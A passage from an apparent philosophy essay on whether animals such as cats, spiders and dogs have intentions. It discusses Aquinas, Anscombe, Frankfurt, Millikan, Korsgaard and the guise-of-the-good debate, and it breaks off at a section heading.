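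### Moved "as it were, by another"

Aquinas's claim that another moves the animal is harder to defend. An arrow gets its aim and force from the archer, but a thirsty dog crosses the room out of its own desire and on its own legs. So who is the "other" that moves it?

Aquinas's answer is God, who gave the dog the nature from which its desires come. In *Man's Ultimate End* he says that everything in nature that lacks reason is related to God as an instrument is to its user. But the origin of a desire doesn't determine whose desire it is. The woman's thirst also comes from her nature. Aquinas even holds that nature fixes the human will on the good in general and leaves it free to choose only among particular goods, yet he doesn't infer that something else is moving her when she gets up for a glass of water.

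Aquinas also knew that the arrow was an imperfect comparison. In *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, he says that the archer forces a direction on the arrow, whereas natural things have within them a principle of their own inclination, so that in a way they "go themselves and are not merely led". One example is a stone that falls because it is heavy. Having such an inclination is not enough to show that the dog intends an end, because the stone has one too, and nobody thinks that a falling stone intends to reach the ground.

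An animal moves itself in a fuller sense than a stone does. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, asks how a movement that some part or state of an agent causes can count as the agent's own, and he compares the agent to a football team. When a receiver catches the quarterback's throw and runs into the end zone, the team has scored, because the players were doing their jobs within the team. Similarly, desire's function is to track what is good for the animal and move the whole animal toward it, so when desire causes a movement, the animal is moving itself. McAdam counts black bears and giraffes as self-movers along with us. His account builds on an Aristotelian picture of living things, so a follower of Aquinas would find it awkward to dismiss.

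One can reach a similar result with less theory by watching a spider. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. He asked whether the agent is guiding the movement while it occurs, whereas most philosophers of the time looked at how the movement came about. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, by Di Nucci, quotes his example of a driver who lets a car coast downhill. The driver may be satisfied with its speed and direction and never intervene, but the car is under his guidance as long as he is ready and able to correct it.

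Frankfurt thought that spiders guide their movements as well. In the example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from him, a spider walks across a table, controlling its legs to get from one place to another. If someone picks the spider up and carries it across, it ends up in the same place without having done anything. The lecture course *Mind and Reality* reconstructs his argument from such cases. The contrast between acting and merely being moved is the same in the lives of spiders as in human life. Spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in their case or, since the contrast is the same, in ours.

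If an animal is always moved by something else, then the walking spider and the spider in someone's hand are both like the arrow. They plainly differ, so Aquinas has misdescribed the walking spider. But Frankfurt's argument doesn't support the view that animals have intentions, because it assumes that spiders have none. If the argument succeeds, Aquinas was wrong about what moves the animal but may still be right that the animal doesn't intend anything.

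That assumption now looks less safe. The lecturer used to tell students that no amount of research would produce a convincing case for intentions in spiders, but has since indicated that this was a mistake. Frankfurt also has to explain when the spider itself is guiding its movements, since the web guides its steps too. His definition of purposive behaviour as behaviour that adjusts to make up for interference also seems to cover what a thermostat does.

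### An animal kind of intention

De Haan thinks that Aquinas grants animals more than the arrow example suggests. In his treatment of human action, Aquinas repeatedly asks whether animals share some element of it, such as enjoyment, intention, choice or command. De Haan proposes that each of these articles introduces an imperfect, non-rational version of the element, though readers usually take them to deny that animals share it. An animal would then have something analogous to intention, which combines a perception that a thing is worth pursuing in a certain way with a desire to pursue it.

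He complains that the sheep is a poor example of what animals do. A sheep that bolts from a wolf is only reacting, as most hikers would to a grizzly bear. The wolf is a better example, because it distinguishes prey from other animals, tries to surprise its prey, and coordinates with its pack when hunting. Clark's nutcrackers hide more than 30,000 pine seeds a year and find many of them again over the following six months. Calling all of this "instinct" uses one word for very different abilities. De Haan adds that trained dogs and horses can disobey, and that we can reasonably hold them to account for it even though they are not responsible in the strict sense.

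This reading of Aquinas fits what he says about intention better than what he says about choice. He says that animals intend an end in one sense. In *Man's Ultimate End* he also distinguishes animals, which apprehend the end their nature leads them to, from lifeless things, which don't, so the wolf can be placed somewhere between the arrow and the archer. But he says flatly that animals are not competent to choose, and it is difficult to read that as introducing a lesser kind of choice.

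Despite his talk of analogous forms, De Haan writes that animals "lack intention, but exhibit conation", where conation is roughly striving. On his view, they can become attuned to which activities go with which results, but they don't grasp an end as an end or an action as ordered to it. He therefore keeps Aquinas's test for intention and the verdict that animals fail it, but gives a much better description of what they have instead. Following Alasdair MacIntyre and others, he adds that no creature can reason about what to do, or act intentionally, without language. Aquinas requires only that a creature understand how means relate to ends, so on his account language matters only if that understanding depends on it.

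A Thomist, or follower of Aquinas, can concede that the spider guides its own legs, that the wolf's desires are its own, and that the arrow is a poor model for either animal. She may say that Aquinas used "as it were" as a hedge and meant only that the animal doesn't set its course by understanding where it leads. She will insist that guiding a movement is different from directing it to an end. The spider corrects its steps as it goes, but to direct its walk to an end, it would have to relate the walk to what the walk is for.

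She may also want to keep the view that God relates the walk to its end. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, translates the passage in which Aquinas uses the same archer and arrow to argue that God exists. Aquinas says that natural bodies without knowledge regularly reach what is best, and that they could not do so unless something with knowledge directed them, so such a director must exist. Someone who thinks that natural selection explains why a spider's legs and desires serve it so well will reject this argument. But the claim about knowledge doesn't depend on the argument. Even if nobody directs the spider, it may still be true that the spider doesn't direct itself, because it doesn't know what its walking is for.

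Aquinas gives two standards for how much a creature must know to direct itself to an end. In the article on intention, the animal falls short because it doesn't think that its movement will gain the end. In the article on the voluntary, perfect knowledge also requires knowing the end "under the aspect of end", which seems to require having the concept of an end. A dog that paws at a gate because it knows that pawing opens the gate would meet the standard in the article on intention, even if it never had a thought about ends as such. A Thomist could insist that the concept is necessary, but she would have to explain how a woman who turns on a tap, thinking only of the tap and the water, meets this requirement when the dog does not. The Thomist might reply that the woman could say what she was turning the tap for if asked. That may well be true, but it adds a requirement of speech that Aquinas's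 test for intention did not include.

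## Wanting something and seeing it as good

If someone does ask the woman what she turned the tap on for, she will say that she was thirsty, and nobody would then ask what was good about a drink. Philosophers from Aristotle to Anscombe and Davidson have thought that whoever acts intentionally sees something good in what they do or pursue, as she did in a glass of water. This thesis is called the guise of the good. If it is true, the cat intends to catch the bird only if it can see catching the bird as good, and it isn't obvious what that would take.

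Being good for a creature, attracting it, and being judged good by it are three different things. A plant in dry soil grows deeper roots. Water is good for the plant but doesn't look good to it, because nothing looks any way to a plant. Poisoned bait attracts a fox although it is bad for the fox. A patient after an operation may find his porridge revolting and still judge that it would be good to eat it.

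Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, find a similar division in Aquinas. Plants tend toward what is good for them, animals pursue good things that they perceive, and people pursue things that they think of as good. They add that an animal can perceive something that is good for it without perceiving *that* the thing is good for it.

An end needn't really be good for the agent who intends it, since people light cigarettes intentionally. But a defender of the guise of the good can say that the agent must either be attracted to the end or judge it favourably. The porridge looks awful to the patient and doesn't attract him, at least in the way a smell attracts a dog, but he eats it intentionally and thinks well of eating it. If a man can eat a fourth slice of cake while thinking that he shouldn't, then a favourable judgement isn't necessary either, but the cake still looks good to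 him.

### What makes an action intelligible

The best argument for the thesis starts from how we expect people to explain what they want. If we ask a man why he wants something, we expect him to tell us what counts in its favor, not how he came to want it. Anscombe imagined someone who says that he wants a saucer of mud, but doesn't want it for anything. We wouldn't understand why he wanted it. If he said that mud soothes his insect bites, we would understand, even if we thought he was wrong about mud.

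Anscombe called an answer of this kind a desirability characterization. It presents what the person wants as pleasant, healthy, fair, helpful to a friend or good in some other way, so there is no need to ask what is good about it. The person may be wrong that the thing has that feature, but Anscombe held that the good they have in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", as relief from itching is. Davidson made the similar but weaker claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that from the agent's point of view there was "something to be said for the action".

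Warren Quinn imagines a man with an unaccountable impulse to turn on every radio he sees. The example seems to support Anscombe, but it is better evidence that goodness is connected with an action's making sense than with its being intentional. Boyle and Lavin report T. M. Scanlon's conclusion that such an impulse does nothing to justify what the man does, and that we hesitate to call it a desire. We can't see the point of what he does, and perhaps he can't either. Yet he presumably walks over to the radio, finds the switch, and tries again if it sticks, so it is hard to deny that he turns it on intentionally.

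Boyle and Lavin agree that intuitions about cases are not enough. They begin instead from the word "because" in "The cat is crouching because it is stalking a bird", which explains one thing the cat is doing by something larger it is doing. A plant may also be budding because it is growing a new leaf. But we don't explain why a raindrop passes a treetop by saying it is on its way to the ground. (A dryer shakes because it is running its spin cycle, but it doesn't shake *in order to* run it.) They argue that explanations like those of the cat and the plant fit only things whose kind has its own ends, and that these ends supply a standard by which a member of the kind does well or badly.

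Boyle and Lavin think that in people, the explanation also has to be one that the agent accepts. The woman is walking down the street because she is buying milk only if she accepts that this is why she is walking. She can't have learned this by watching herself, since it isn't true until she accepts it. So she needs some other ground for accepting it, and they conclude that this must be some good that her walk would serve.

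That conclusion seems too quick. Even if explanations of action presuppose facts about what is good for human beings, a person can know why she is acting without having a view about what the explanation presupposes. Boyle and Lavin recognise this, and rely on the further claim that her grounds must suit the kind of judgement she is making. But the thought that she is getting milk and that the shop sells it might be sufficient grounds. The argument also excludes the cat by requiring anyone who acts intentionally to know what they are doing and why, rather than by appealing to goodness.

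### Wanting without the concept of the good

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) complains that the agent in this tradition is "a square", who does nothing unless he finds it desirable. One of his objections is to Davidson's account of a man who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. Davidson wanted the action to follow from the man's attitudes as a conclusion follows from premises, so he expressed the man's desire as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew." Velleman points out that a young child wants things long before it has the concept of the desirable. It is hard to see how anyone could teach a child that concept except by correcting desires the child already has. Velleman discusses only children, but the objection applies at least as well to cats.

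Davidson could answer that the sentence merely expresses the desire and isn't part of what the man has in mind. Velleman replies that the desire could then move the man to act without his grasping anything that counts in favor of the action.

Boyle and Lavin defend the thesis by comparing goodness with truth. A girl can believe that the dog is in the garden without having thought "it is true that the dog is in the garden". But if she can wonder whether the dog is there, and treats barking as relevant and the colour of her shoes as irrelevant, she is using truth as a standard. In the same way, a child who can consider reasons for going outside is using goodness as a standard, whether or not she has a word for it.

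This is a good answer for a five-year-old girl, but it doesn't help with a baby who reaches for a spoon and can't yet consider anything. Boyle and Lavin accept that infants and dogs act toward goals, but reserve intentional action for creatures that can reflect. The reviewer of *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also remarks that the thesis may seem more plausible if it covers only rational agents. This restriction avoids the counterexample only by assuming that the baby doesn't intend to get the spoon.

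Velleman also rejects the comparison with truth. Believing something involves regarding it as true, but in a sense so does imagining it. A boy who imagines that he is a pirate pictures himself as already being one, rather than treating piracy as something to bring about. Belief differs from imagination because we regulate our beliefs to get the truth right, and give them up when the evidence goes against them. Velleman argues that we don't regulate our desires in this way to get the good right. Desire tracks only what is attainable. We can wish for the impossible, or hope that something has already happened, but we can't desire a thing once it seems impossible or already done. We can, however, go on desiring a thing that seems bad, as when a man still wants a drink after learning that drink is ruining his liver.

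Sergio Tenenbaum's version of the thesis allows for the drinker. According to the review of *Appearances of the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he identifies desiring something with its appearing good to the agent from some evaluative perspective. Boyle and Lavin use the same idea, and compare such a desire to the way a stick in water still looks bent after we know it is straight. Tenenbaum takes intention, by contrast, to be an unconditional judgement that something is good, where "good" means roughly "to be done". But "to be done" can mean that one *should* do a thing or only that one is going to do it. A cat whose mind is set on a bird might be in the second kind of state without any thought of what it should do.

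### Despair and bad reasons

In *Paradise Lost*, Satan resolves "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thought Satan could make sense of this if we asked him what was good about evil. He might reply that obeying the good is slavish and that he keeps his liberty by refusing. Velleman calls this figure "a rather sappy Satan" because he loves liberty and glory, and so still pursues goods.

Velleman imagines himself in such despair that he keeps the shades drawn and smashes crockery. He smashes things because doing so is utterly worthless, not to feel better, which strikes him as one more ludicrous project. If smashing things began to seem good, he would make a point of not doing it.

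Boyle and Lavin reply that when people do what they judge worthless, something about the action still appeals to them despite their judgement. This describes the man with the cake well. The man in despair doesn't seem divided in this way, because he does the act precisely because it is worthless. One could say that the defiance appeals to him, but if whatever moves a person counts as an apparent good simply because it moved him, every action would have one by definition. Boyle and Lavin think that examples can't settle the matter, since the two sides also disagree about how to describe them. They point out that a jilted man may see nothing good in his rival's injury but a great deal of good in getting even.

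Kieran Setiya, whom Boyle and Lavin quote, makes the simpler objection that someone who acts on a reason takes it as *his* reason but needn't take it to be a *good* one. For example, a driver who shouts at a cyclist can explain that the cyclist held him up for ten seconds, and agree at once that this was no reason to shout.

Boyle and Lavin trace the objection to the causal theory of action, on which an intentional action is a bodily movement caused by the right mental states. On that theory, it doesn't matter whether the states present anything as good, so long as they produce the movement. They argue that the theory is circular. If I want to go to the shop and a gale blows me there, I haven't done what I wanted, because I wanted to *go*. So the desire can't be described without mentioning intentional action, which the desire is supposed to explain.

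The gale is a problem for anyone who hopes to build intentional action out of simpler parts, but it doesn't undermine Setiya's point. We can agree that wanting to go somewhere is wanting to act, and still think that the driver shouted for a reason he considers worthless. Shouting plausibly attracted him in some way, perhaps as a release. If so, his intention required only that something about the action attract him, and an animal could meet that condition. Saemi (2020), in *Aiming at the good*, argues for a version of the thesis that includes animals and still allows people to do what they know to be bad.

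### How a mouse looks to a hawk

In *Interacting with Animals* (2011), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains how things can attract an animal that makes no judgements about them. She starts from the evolution of perception, about 600 million years ago. Awareness of its surroundings would have helped an organism only if something in them attracted or repelled it. So perception came with hunger and thirst, pain and pleasure, fear and security. An animal therefore experiences the world as good or bad for itself.

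On the account Kohler (2021) describes, a bird of prey instinctively sees a small rodent as prey, and this way of seeing it is connected to the movements of the chase. We might say that the mouse looks "to be eaten" to the hawk, and the hawk looks "to be fled" to the mouse. Korsgaard calls this a primitively normative response. The animal's perception guides it according to a standard for what it should do, but the animal need not know that the standard exists. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) argues that other animals cannot act on the thought that they *ought* to do something.

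Korsgaard's hawk, which sees a mouse as prey, is like Avicenna's sheep, which perceives the wolf as an enemy, and Scotus's doubt about the sheep applies here too. Perhaps the hawk sees only something small, brown and moving, and that is enough to start the chase. Saying that it sees the mouse "as prey" would tell us more if, for instance, the same mouse looked different to a hungry hawk and a full one. Instinct can't fully explain how animals see things either, because a cat that runs to the drawer where its owner keeps the treats wasn't born seeing drawers in any special way. Still, Korsgaard shows that an animal can be attracted to something without first making a judgement, since her hawk pursues the mouse because of how the mouse looks to it.

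### Describing and directing at once

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains representations by their biological functions, argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that some representations both describe the world and direct action. If so, an animal's way of seeing something could also direct what it does. Millikan names these representations after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and explains their two functions with Anscombe's comparison of a shopping list and an inventory. If the groceries in the bag don't match the shopping list, the mistake is in the bag, but if they don't match the inventory, the mistake is in the list.

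Her simplest example is a hen that finds food and calls her chicks. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them ("come here now and eat"). It can do this only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes the situation ("here's food now"). The chicks just go to the food, without having to form a belief about it, consult their desire to eat, and work out that they should go to the hen.

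In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan (2021) argues that perception can combine the two jobs in a single animal. A detector in the frog's optic nerve fires when a fly passes. We could translate the firing as "there's a fly here now" or as "snap here now", but both translations attribute too much to the frog. It has no signal for "there's no fly here now", or for a fish that was there on Tuesday. The signal ties a situation directly to an action, and the frog never represents eating flies as a goal when no fly is there.

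Beliefs and desires are more demanding, because an animal has to combine them to make use of either. To go and get food from behind the barn, for example, it must both want food and know that the food is there. Millikan calls combining the two practical inference. She suspects that many animals never separate them in the first place.

A combined state does seem to be enough for pursuit, since it can steer a cat toward a bird and keep steering it as the bird moves. Millikan would even say that the cat's purpose is "intentional", but she means only that the cat reaches its goal through an inner representation. A blink, by contrast, has the biological purpose of keeping sand out of the eye but involves no representation of sand.

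Millikan thinks human intentions are probably combined states too. The woman's intention to buy milk on Monday directs her to the shop and also represents where she will be that day, so she can arrange the rest of her day around it. So if the cat doesn't intend to catch the bird, the reason can't be just that one of its states both describes and directs. Millikan notes, however, that the frog's signal goes from the situation to an action, whereas the woman's intention goes from a goal to a picture of the future.

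Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that, on theories like Millikan's, *every* representation is a combined one. If that is right, calling a state combined won't distinguish frogs from people, and we would do better to ask what a creature can do with its representation of an end.

### What a separate end adds

Ward (2026) proposes a test for whether a state represents something to be brought about. The state must help produce the outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any one behaviour, because we mention goals to explain how a creature gets the same result when conditions change. A signal that can produce only a snap of the tongue fails this test, and Ward thinks we should attribute such representations much more sparingly.

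Suppose the cat has only a combined state, in which the sight of the bird directs it along the hedge. If the bird hops behind the shed and someone shuts the gate, that state no longer directs the cat to do anything. A cat that represents catching the bird separately from the sight of it can keep that end even when it has no way of achieving it, and can look for a way. Millikan regards the ability to represent a goal that one doesn't yet know how to act on as more advanced than the use of simple combined states.

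A separate end also lets an agent compare ends. The woman can weigh making pancakes against getting to work early while still in bed, with neither the shop nor the office in view. When two combined states compete, the stronger wins, as when a second bird comes to look more attractive than the first. The woman can also give up an end when nothing around her has changed. If her son phones to say that he has bought milk, she turns back, although the shop is still open and looks the same. The cat with only combined states stops when the bird flies off or something else attracts it more.

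A creature could keep an end in mind, prefer another to it and drop the first without having the concept of the good or ever thinking that anything was worth having. It isn't obvious that it would need words, either. If a cat chasing a bird loses sight of it, finds the gate shut and goes round by the wall, the cat seems to be looking for a new means to the same end, unless each stretch of the route merely prompts the next.

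## Anscombe on intentions that cannot be expressed

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what the natural expression of an intention is, and told the reader to look at a cat when it stalks a bird, or at a beast when it wants to escape. Anscombe, his former student and the book's English translator, agreed that animals have intentions but denied that they express them, because she thought expressing an intention always depends on a convention, as speaking does.

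This disagreement is partly about a word. Duncan Richter remarks in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* that Wittgenstein used the phrase only once and that nobody is known to have been misled by it. Anscombe's objection still matters here because it rests on her view that a creature can have an intention without being able to put it into words. She also tied human intention very closely to what people can say about their actions, and it isn't obvious that she can hold both views.

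### Showing an intention and expressing one

Wittgenstein pointed to the cat to stop people looking for their intentions inside themselves, as though "a particular tickle" came with each one. We can see that the cat is after the bird from what it is doing, without first studying its state of mind. In the same way, we hear pain in a scream, and a scream is surely a natural expression of pain. So it seems we could also call the stalking an expression of the cat's intention.

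Anscombe answered by comparison with a stalling car, which is about to stop, though nobody would call the stalling an expression of that. Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, explains Anscombe's point by comparing intentions with emotions. A man who shouts "I'm scared!" at a spider does much the same thing as a man who jumps and screams, and the words can take the place of the scream. But no particular noise or face goes with intending to see a film, so a man who says he is going to the cinema tonight isn't putting into words something he might have conveyed with a squeal. Wittgenstein also noticed this, and wrote that there is "no cry of intention".

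What the man says about the cinema can also turn out untrue. Suppose he says that he is just going to get up, and he is still in bed at noon. His wife can fairly ask why he didn't get up, and he can't reply that he wasn't talking about the future. "I'm scared" can be insincere, but it doesn't describe a future event.

Mikel Burley thinks the word "express" is ambiguous between displaying something and deliberately revealing it to someone, and that the cat only displays its intention. Charles Taylor draws a similar line between a tired face, which merely lets us see the tiredness, and a welcoming smile, which communicates the welcome. The distinction is good, but it doesn't explain why Anscombe treated intention and emotion differently. A frightened face needn't communicate anything either, and she had no objection to calling it a natural expression of fear.

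Gustafsson (2012) gives a better explanation in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, pointing out that the cat's stalking is itself a step toward catching the bird. A statement of intention usually isn't a step toward anything. When the woman says on Sunday that she will buy milk on Monday, saying so doesn't bring her closer to buying it. Her words can also be a lie, whereas what a person does to reach a goal cannot misrepresent that goal. Richter gives the example of a man who walks down a street to make a friend believe that he is going to the museum. His walk doesn't express a false intention to visit the museum, because it is part of carrying out his real intention to deceive his friend.

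The cat shows its intention by carrying it out. People do this too, but they can also say what they intend before they act on it.

### The stalking cat and the limed twig

Anscombe attributes intentions to animals because we describe what they do in the way we describe intentional action. We can say that a cat is crouching and slinking along with its whiskers twitching, which is close to a merely physical description. We can also say that in doing this it is stalking a bird. The wider description explains why the cat is crouching, just as "he is filling the tank" explains why a man is pumping.

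A wider description isn't enough, because it also fits organs. The right ventricle of the heart pushes blood into the pulmonary artery in order to get it to the lungs. Marcus observes in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes* that nobody is tempted to think the ventricle intends this. Anscombe therefore adds that the cat perceives the bird, and mentions what the cat does if it catches the bird. She describes wanting in a similar way. A dog that smells meat on the other side of a door scratches round the edges and snuffles along the bottom. It moves toward the meat and knows, or at least has the opinion, that the meat is there.

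These conditions exclude the ventricle, but they may not exclude the thermostat, which has a sensor and warms the room by closing a switch. That depends largely on whether sensing the temperature counts as perceiving it. Anscombe doesn't need to settle whether the cat perceives, since everyone agrees that cats perceive birds.

She also had to explain how an animal's intentions fit her claim that an action is always intentional *under a description*. In *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, Anscombe (1981) gives the example of someone who means to be using the pen in her hand but doesn't know that it is Smith's. Her action is intentional under the description "using this pen" but not under the description "using Smith's pen", although she is doing only one thing. The objection is that a bird without language has no descriptions under which its actions could be intentional.

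In a reply that Richter quotes at length, Anscombe describes a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. Someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds, so the bird's single landing is both a landing on the twig and a landing in lime. The bird wanted to land on the twig but not on a twig covered in lime, so its landing was intentional under one description and unintentional under the other. We are the ones who use these descriptions, whereas Anscombe thought her opponent must be imagining the description as "in some sense written into something inside the agent". We can say that the bird took landing on the twig to be a way of getting at the seed, which is only a roundabout way of saying what it wanted.

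The example shows that an agent doesn't need to think about descriptions for the distinction to apply to it. But several descriptions fit what the bird wanted, including "landing on the twig", "landing by the seed" and "landing where it landed yesterday". If we supply the descriptions, something about the bird has to make some of them correct and others incorrect.

### What people know about their own actions

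For human action, Anscombe could answer that the agent knows which descriptions are correct. A woman walking to the shop can say what she is doing without looking to see. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. One of her examples is a man who directs a building project that he can't see. A passer-by knows that a house is going up because he can see it going up. The director knows because he gave the orders, and the house is going up because of what he has in mind. Anscombe borrowed a phrase from Aquinas for this, and said that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". (She also saw the difficulty that the builders may not be carrying out his orders, in which case it is hard to see how he *knows* what they are building.)

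In Anscombe's view, an agent's practical knowledge gives the descriptions under which what the agent does is intentional. A cat can't give any descriptions. It seems to follow either that the cat has no intentions, which Anscombe denied, or that "intention" has a different meaning when we apply it to cats than when we apply it to people. The second conclusion would make her remarks about animals much less interesting, because they would show only that one word has two uses.

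One might object that people don't need practical knowledge to act intentionally. Davidson suggested that a man writing on a stack of carbon paper might make ten copies intentionally without knowing whether he is making ten. Michael Thompson replied that such a man would ordinarily check the sheets and go over the ones that hadn't come out. He is then making ten copies throughout, and he knows it. If he has only one attempt and can't check, his success is more like winning a lottery after buying a ticket.

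In the review *Essays on Anscombe's Intention*, Clark describes a case between these two. A form carries the instruction "Press hard, you are making ten copies", so a woman presses hard and doesn't check the copies, though she could. She might admit that she doesn't know whether the tenth sheet is coming out, but she knows why she is pressing hard. This case suggests that a person can act intentionally without knowing that she is succeeding, provided she knows what her action is for. This requirement is weaker than Anscombe's, but it is still not clear that a cat meets it.

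### What makes a description of the bird correct

Richard Moran and Martin Stone defend Anscombe's emphasis on words by arguing that a statement of intention sets a standard that the speaker's action can fall short of. If a man says that he intends to catch a certain train and then doesn't catch it, he has failed to do what he said, unless he was lying or changed his mind. A cat's movements, by contrast, "indicate only what it actually goes on to do", they write.

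If that were true, an animal could never make a mistake, because its movements would only ever have indicated what happened. But the bird in the lime has made a mistake, and so has a hound that barks up an empty tree. Moran and Stone know that we can sometimes see a mistake without the person saying anything. Their example is someone who strokes a wall with a paintbrush he has forgotten to dip in the paint. They say we recognise the mistake because we grasp a description of what he is doing that a human being could give if asked why. The painter could give that description himself, but the hound couldn't, so we would have to supply it.

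As Richter reports, Gustafsson objected that this makes animal intention "just a piece of anthropomorphic fiction". If our words alone set the standard, we could just as well say that the bird meant to land in lime and succeeded. In *Anscombe's Bird, Wittgenstein's Cat* (2016), which Richter discusses in detail, Gustafsson looks for a standard in the bird's biology instead. He argues that pecking at seed is good for birds of this sort (it wouldn't be for a sea eagle), while getting stuck in lime prevents them from doing what they need to do. This has the advantage that lime is bad for the bird whatever anyone says about it.

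Richter answers with the example of a dog that tries to eat chocolate. The dog clearly intends to eat it, even though chocolate can poison dogs. A dog can also intend to chase a ball, even if doing so does it no particular good. And we can tell that a bird is pecking at seed without knowing its species. Richter also points out that an action may be unintentional under a description that mentions nothing harmful. A man who intentionally takes money from the nearest cash machine may also be using the second machine ever installed in the city, without knowing or minding that he is.

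Gustafsson could say that a dog's appetite for rich food is usually good for it, but leads it to eat chocolate just as a fox's appetite leads it to eat poisoned bait. That may well explain why dogs have the appetite, but it doesn't show that *this* dog is after the chocolate and not the wrapper. We would find that out by watching the dog.

Richter recommends watching the animal, because he thinks we can often simply see what it is after. He thinks Anscombe never relied on facts about what is good for a species. When she imagined someone asking why the cat is crouching, her answer was "It's stalking that bird; see, its eye is fixed on it". A bird that flies to a twig, moves along it until it reaches some seed, and pecks at the seed was after the seed. Richter also thinks it is misleading to say that animal and human intentions are two different things. In his view, the difference is that people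 can express their intentions and animals can't.

That is a good answer to Gustafsson, but it doesn't go as far as Richter needs. People can also see that a robot vacuum cleaner is trying to get back to its charger, and few conclude that it has intentions. If we already accept that a creature has intentions, we can often see what they are by looking, but looking helps much less when we want to know whether it has any. We may not even be able to see whether a dog that whines over its empty bowl knows that whining brings water or has only come to associate the two.

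### Whether the cat knows that it is stalking

Marcus accepts that if only rational creatures had practical knowledge, we could hardly deny that "intention" means one thing for people and another for cats. But he thinks cats have practical knowledge too. He holds that one can act in the light of a fact only if one knows it. The cat can slink toward the tree in the light of the fact that there is a bird in it only if it knows that the bird is there. It also keeps out of the bird's line of sight because it is stalking the bird, so Marcus argues that it must know that it is stalking the bird. It doesn't learn this by observing itself, so its knowledge is practical. The ventricle also does one thing in order to do another, but not even partly because it knows what it is doing.

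He finds support in Anscombe's remark that the cat can express neither its intentions nor "any knowledge of its own action". Since she thought that cats have intentions they can't express, he infers that she thought the same about their knowledge of their actions. Aucouturier, who reads Anscombe differently, agrees that the dog at the door knows something but denies that this is practical knowledge. Anscombe's remark is compatible with both readings, because a cat that lacked such knowledge couldn't express it either.

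Marcus's argument has a gap whichever way we read Anscombe. A nervous man may talk too fast because he is nervous, without knowing that he is nervous. Similarly, the cat may keep low because it is stalking, without acting *in the light of the fact* that it is stalking. It would have to perceive the bird, and perhaps where the bird is looking, but nothing in the behaviour described so far requires it to know anything about itself. Marcus would reply that without such knowledge we couldn't make sense of how the cat adapts its means to its end as the situation changes. That is a better argument, but a cat could have the end and see what the situation allows without knowing that it has the end.

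If Marcus is right, practical knowledge isn't what separates people from cats. He admits that this leaves a puzzle, because he has argued elsewhere that our knowledge of what we are doing is knowledge of a judgement about what to do, and he doesn't think cats make such judgements.

### Reason as an added layer

Marcus's solution to the larger puzzle depends on a view about how reason affects an animal's other powers. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, distinguishes two such views. On the one he calls additive, we can first explain perception and desire without mentioning reasons, and then add the ability to reflect. The woman's thirst would be the same sort of thing as the dog's, except that she can also ask whether to drink. Vogler (2019), in *The Intellectual Animal*, describes human beings on this view as "primates with thinking caps".

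On a transformative theory, reason changes the powers it joins. According to Boyle, in *Essentially Rational Animals*, it transforms all our principal mental powers, so that our minds differ in kind from those of other animals. The woman's thirst is already something she can give as a reason, weigh against her operation that afternoon, or decide to ignore. Her thirst and the dog's are different types within the same broad kind.

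Boyle rejects additive theories because they make it hard to see how a person is one thing. If desire works on its own and reason supervises it, we need to explain how the two affect each other, much as Descartes needed to explain how a mind could move a body. Vogler notes that Boyle modelled this objection on Aquinas's objection to a view he attributed to Plato, that a human being has separate animal and rational souls. She thinks Aquinas himself had a transformative theory.

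If transformation is the right model, "intention" need not be ambiguous. Dogs and people would both have intentions, and the ability to express them would be essential to the human form of intention but not to intention in general. Gustafsson, whom Marcus quotes, finds this idea in Anscombe's remark that animal powers are "transposed to a new key" in human life. The thesis *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency* likewise treats what animals do as a kind of process distinct from both plant growth and self-conscious human action.

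This solution is open to an objection. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a critical paper, defends the claim that if animals don't perceive in precisely the sense we do, they don't perceive at all, and one could say the same about intending. If a cat's intention differs in kind from ours, we need to know what the two have in common that makes both *intentions*, and saying that they belong to the same broad kind doesn't tell us. Boyle himself may have moved some way toward the additive side. Roessler points out in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* that Boyle, in recent work, treats the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment, added to a self-awareness that all human minds have.

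### Intentions that can wait

Marcus thinks a human intention is a judgement that an action is to be done, and a person can make such a judgement without acting on it for a while. A woman who hears a mouse in the kitchen can decide to catch it, then go back to sleep, and her intention can last until morning without her keeping the mouse in mind. An animal's intention, by contrast, exists only in what the animal does. Marcus takes this from Gustafsson, who holds that the cat's intention to catch the bird can't exist without some behaviour that carries it out.

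On this view, only a creature that can set itself goals in language can have a pure intention, which is an intention it has not yet done anything to carry out. Marcus interprets "behaviour" broadly. A cat that someone is holding back can still intend to catch the mouse, because it struggles and waits to pounce, and a cat lying hidden by a mouse hole is also doing something to catch the mouse. The hidden cat is keeping still in order to catch the mouse, whereas the woman in bed, even if she is waiting too, isn't staying there for that purpose.

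Pure intentions cause trouble for Moran and Stone as well. They think that Anscombe understood intention by its place in something already under way, so that "I'm buying shoes" explains why a man is crossing the street. Clark raises the case of a man who says that he is going to buy shoes after dinner and then never does anything about it. Nothing is under way for his words to explain. One could say that they would have explained his actions if he had acted, but then his intention and his carrying it out look like two things. This makes it easier to think of his intention as a state of mind that he can be in while doing nothing.

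Marcus's claim about cats is partly factual, so experiments on whether animals prepare for the future bear on it. He protects himself by saying that he wants to draw a line, and that it doesn't matter to him if some animals turn out to be on our side of it. But he also says that only language makes pure intentions possible. An ape that had never learned any language but decided in the evening what it would do in the morning would be evidence against that claim.

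### Who can fail to take the means

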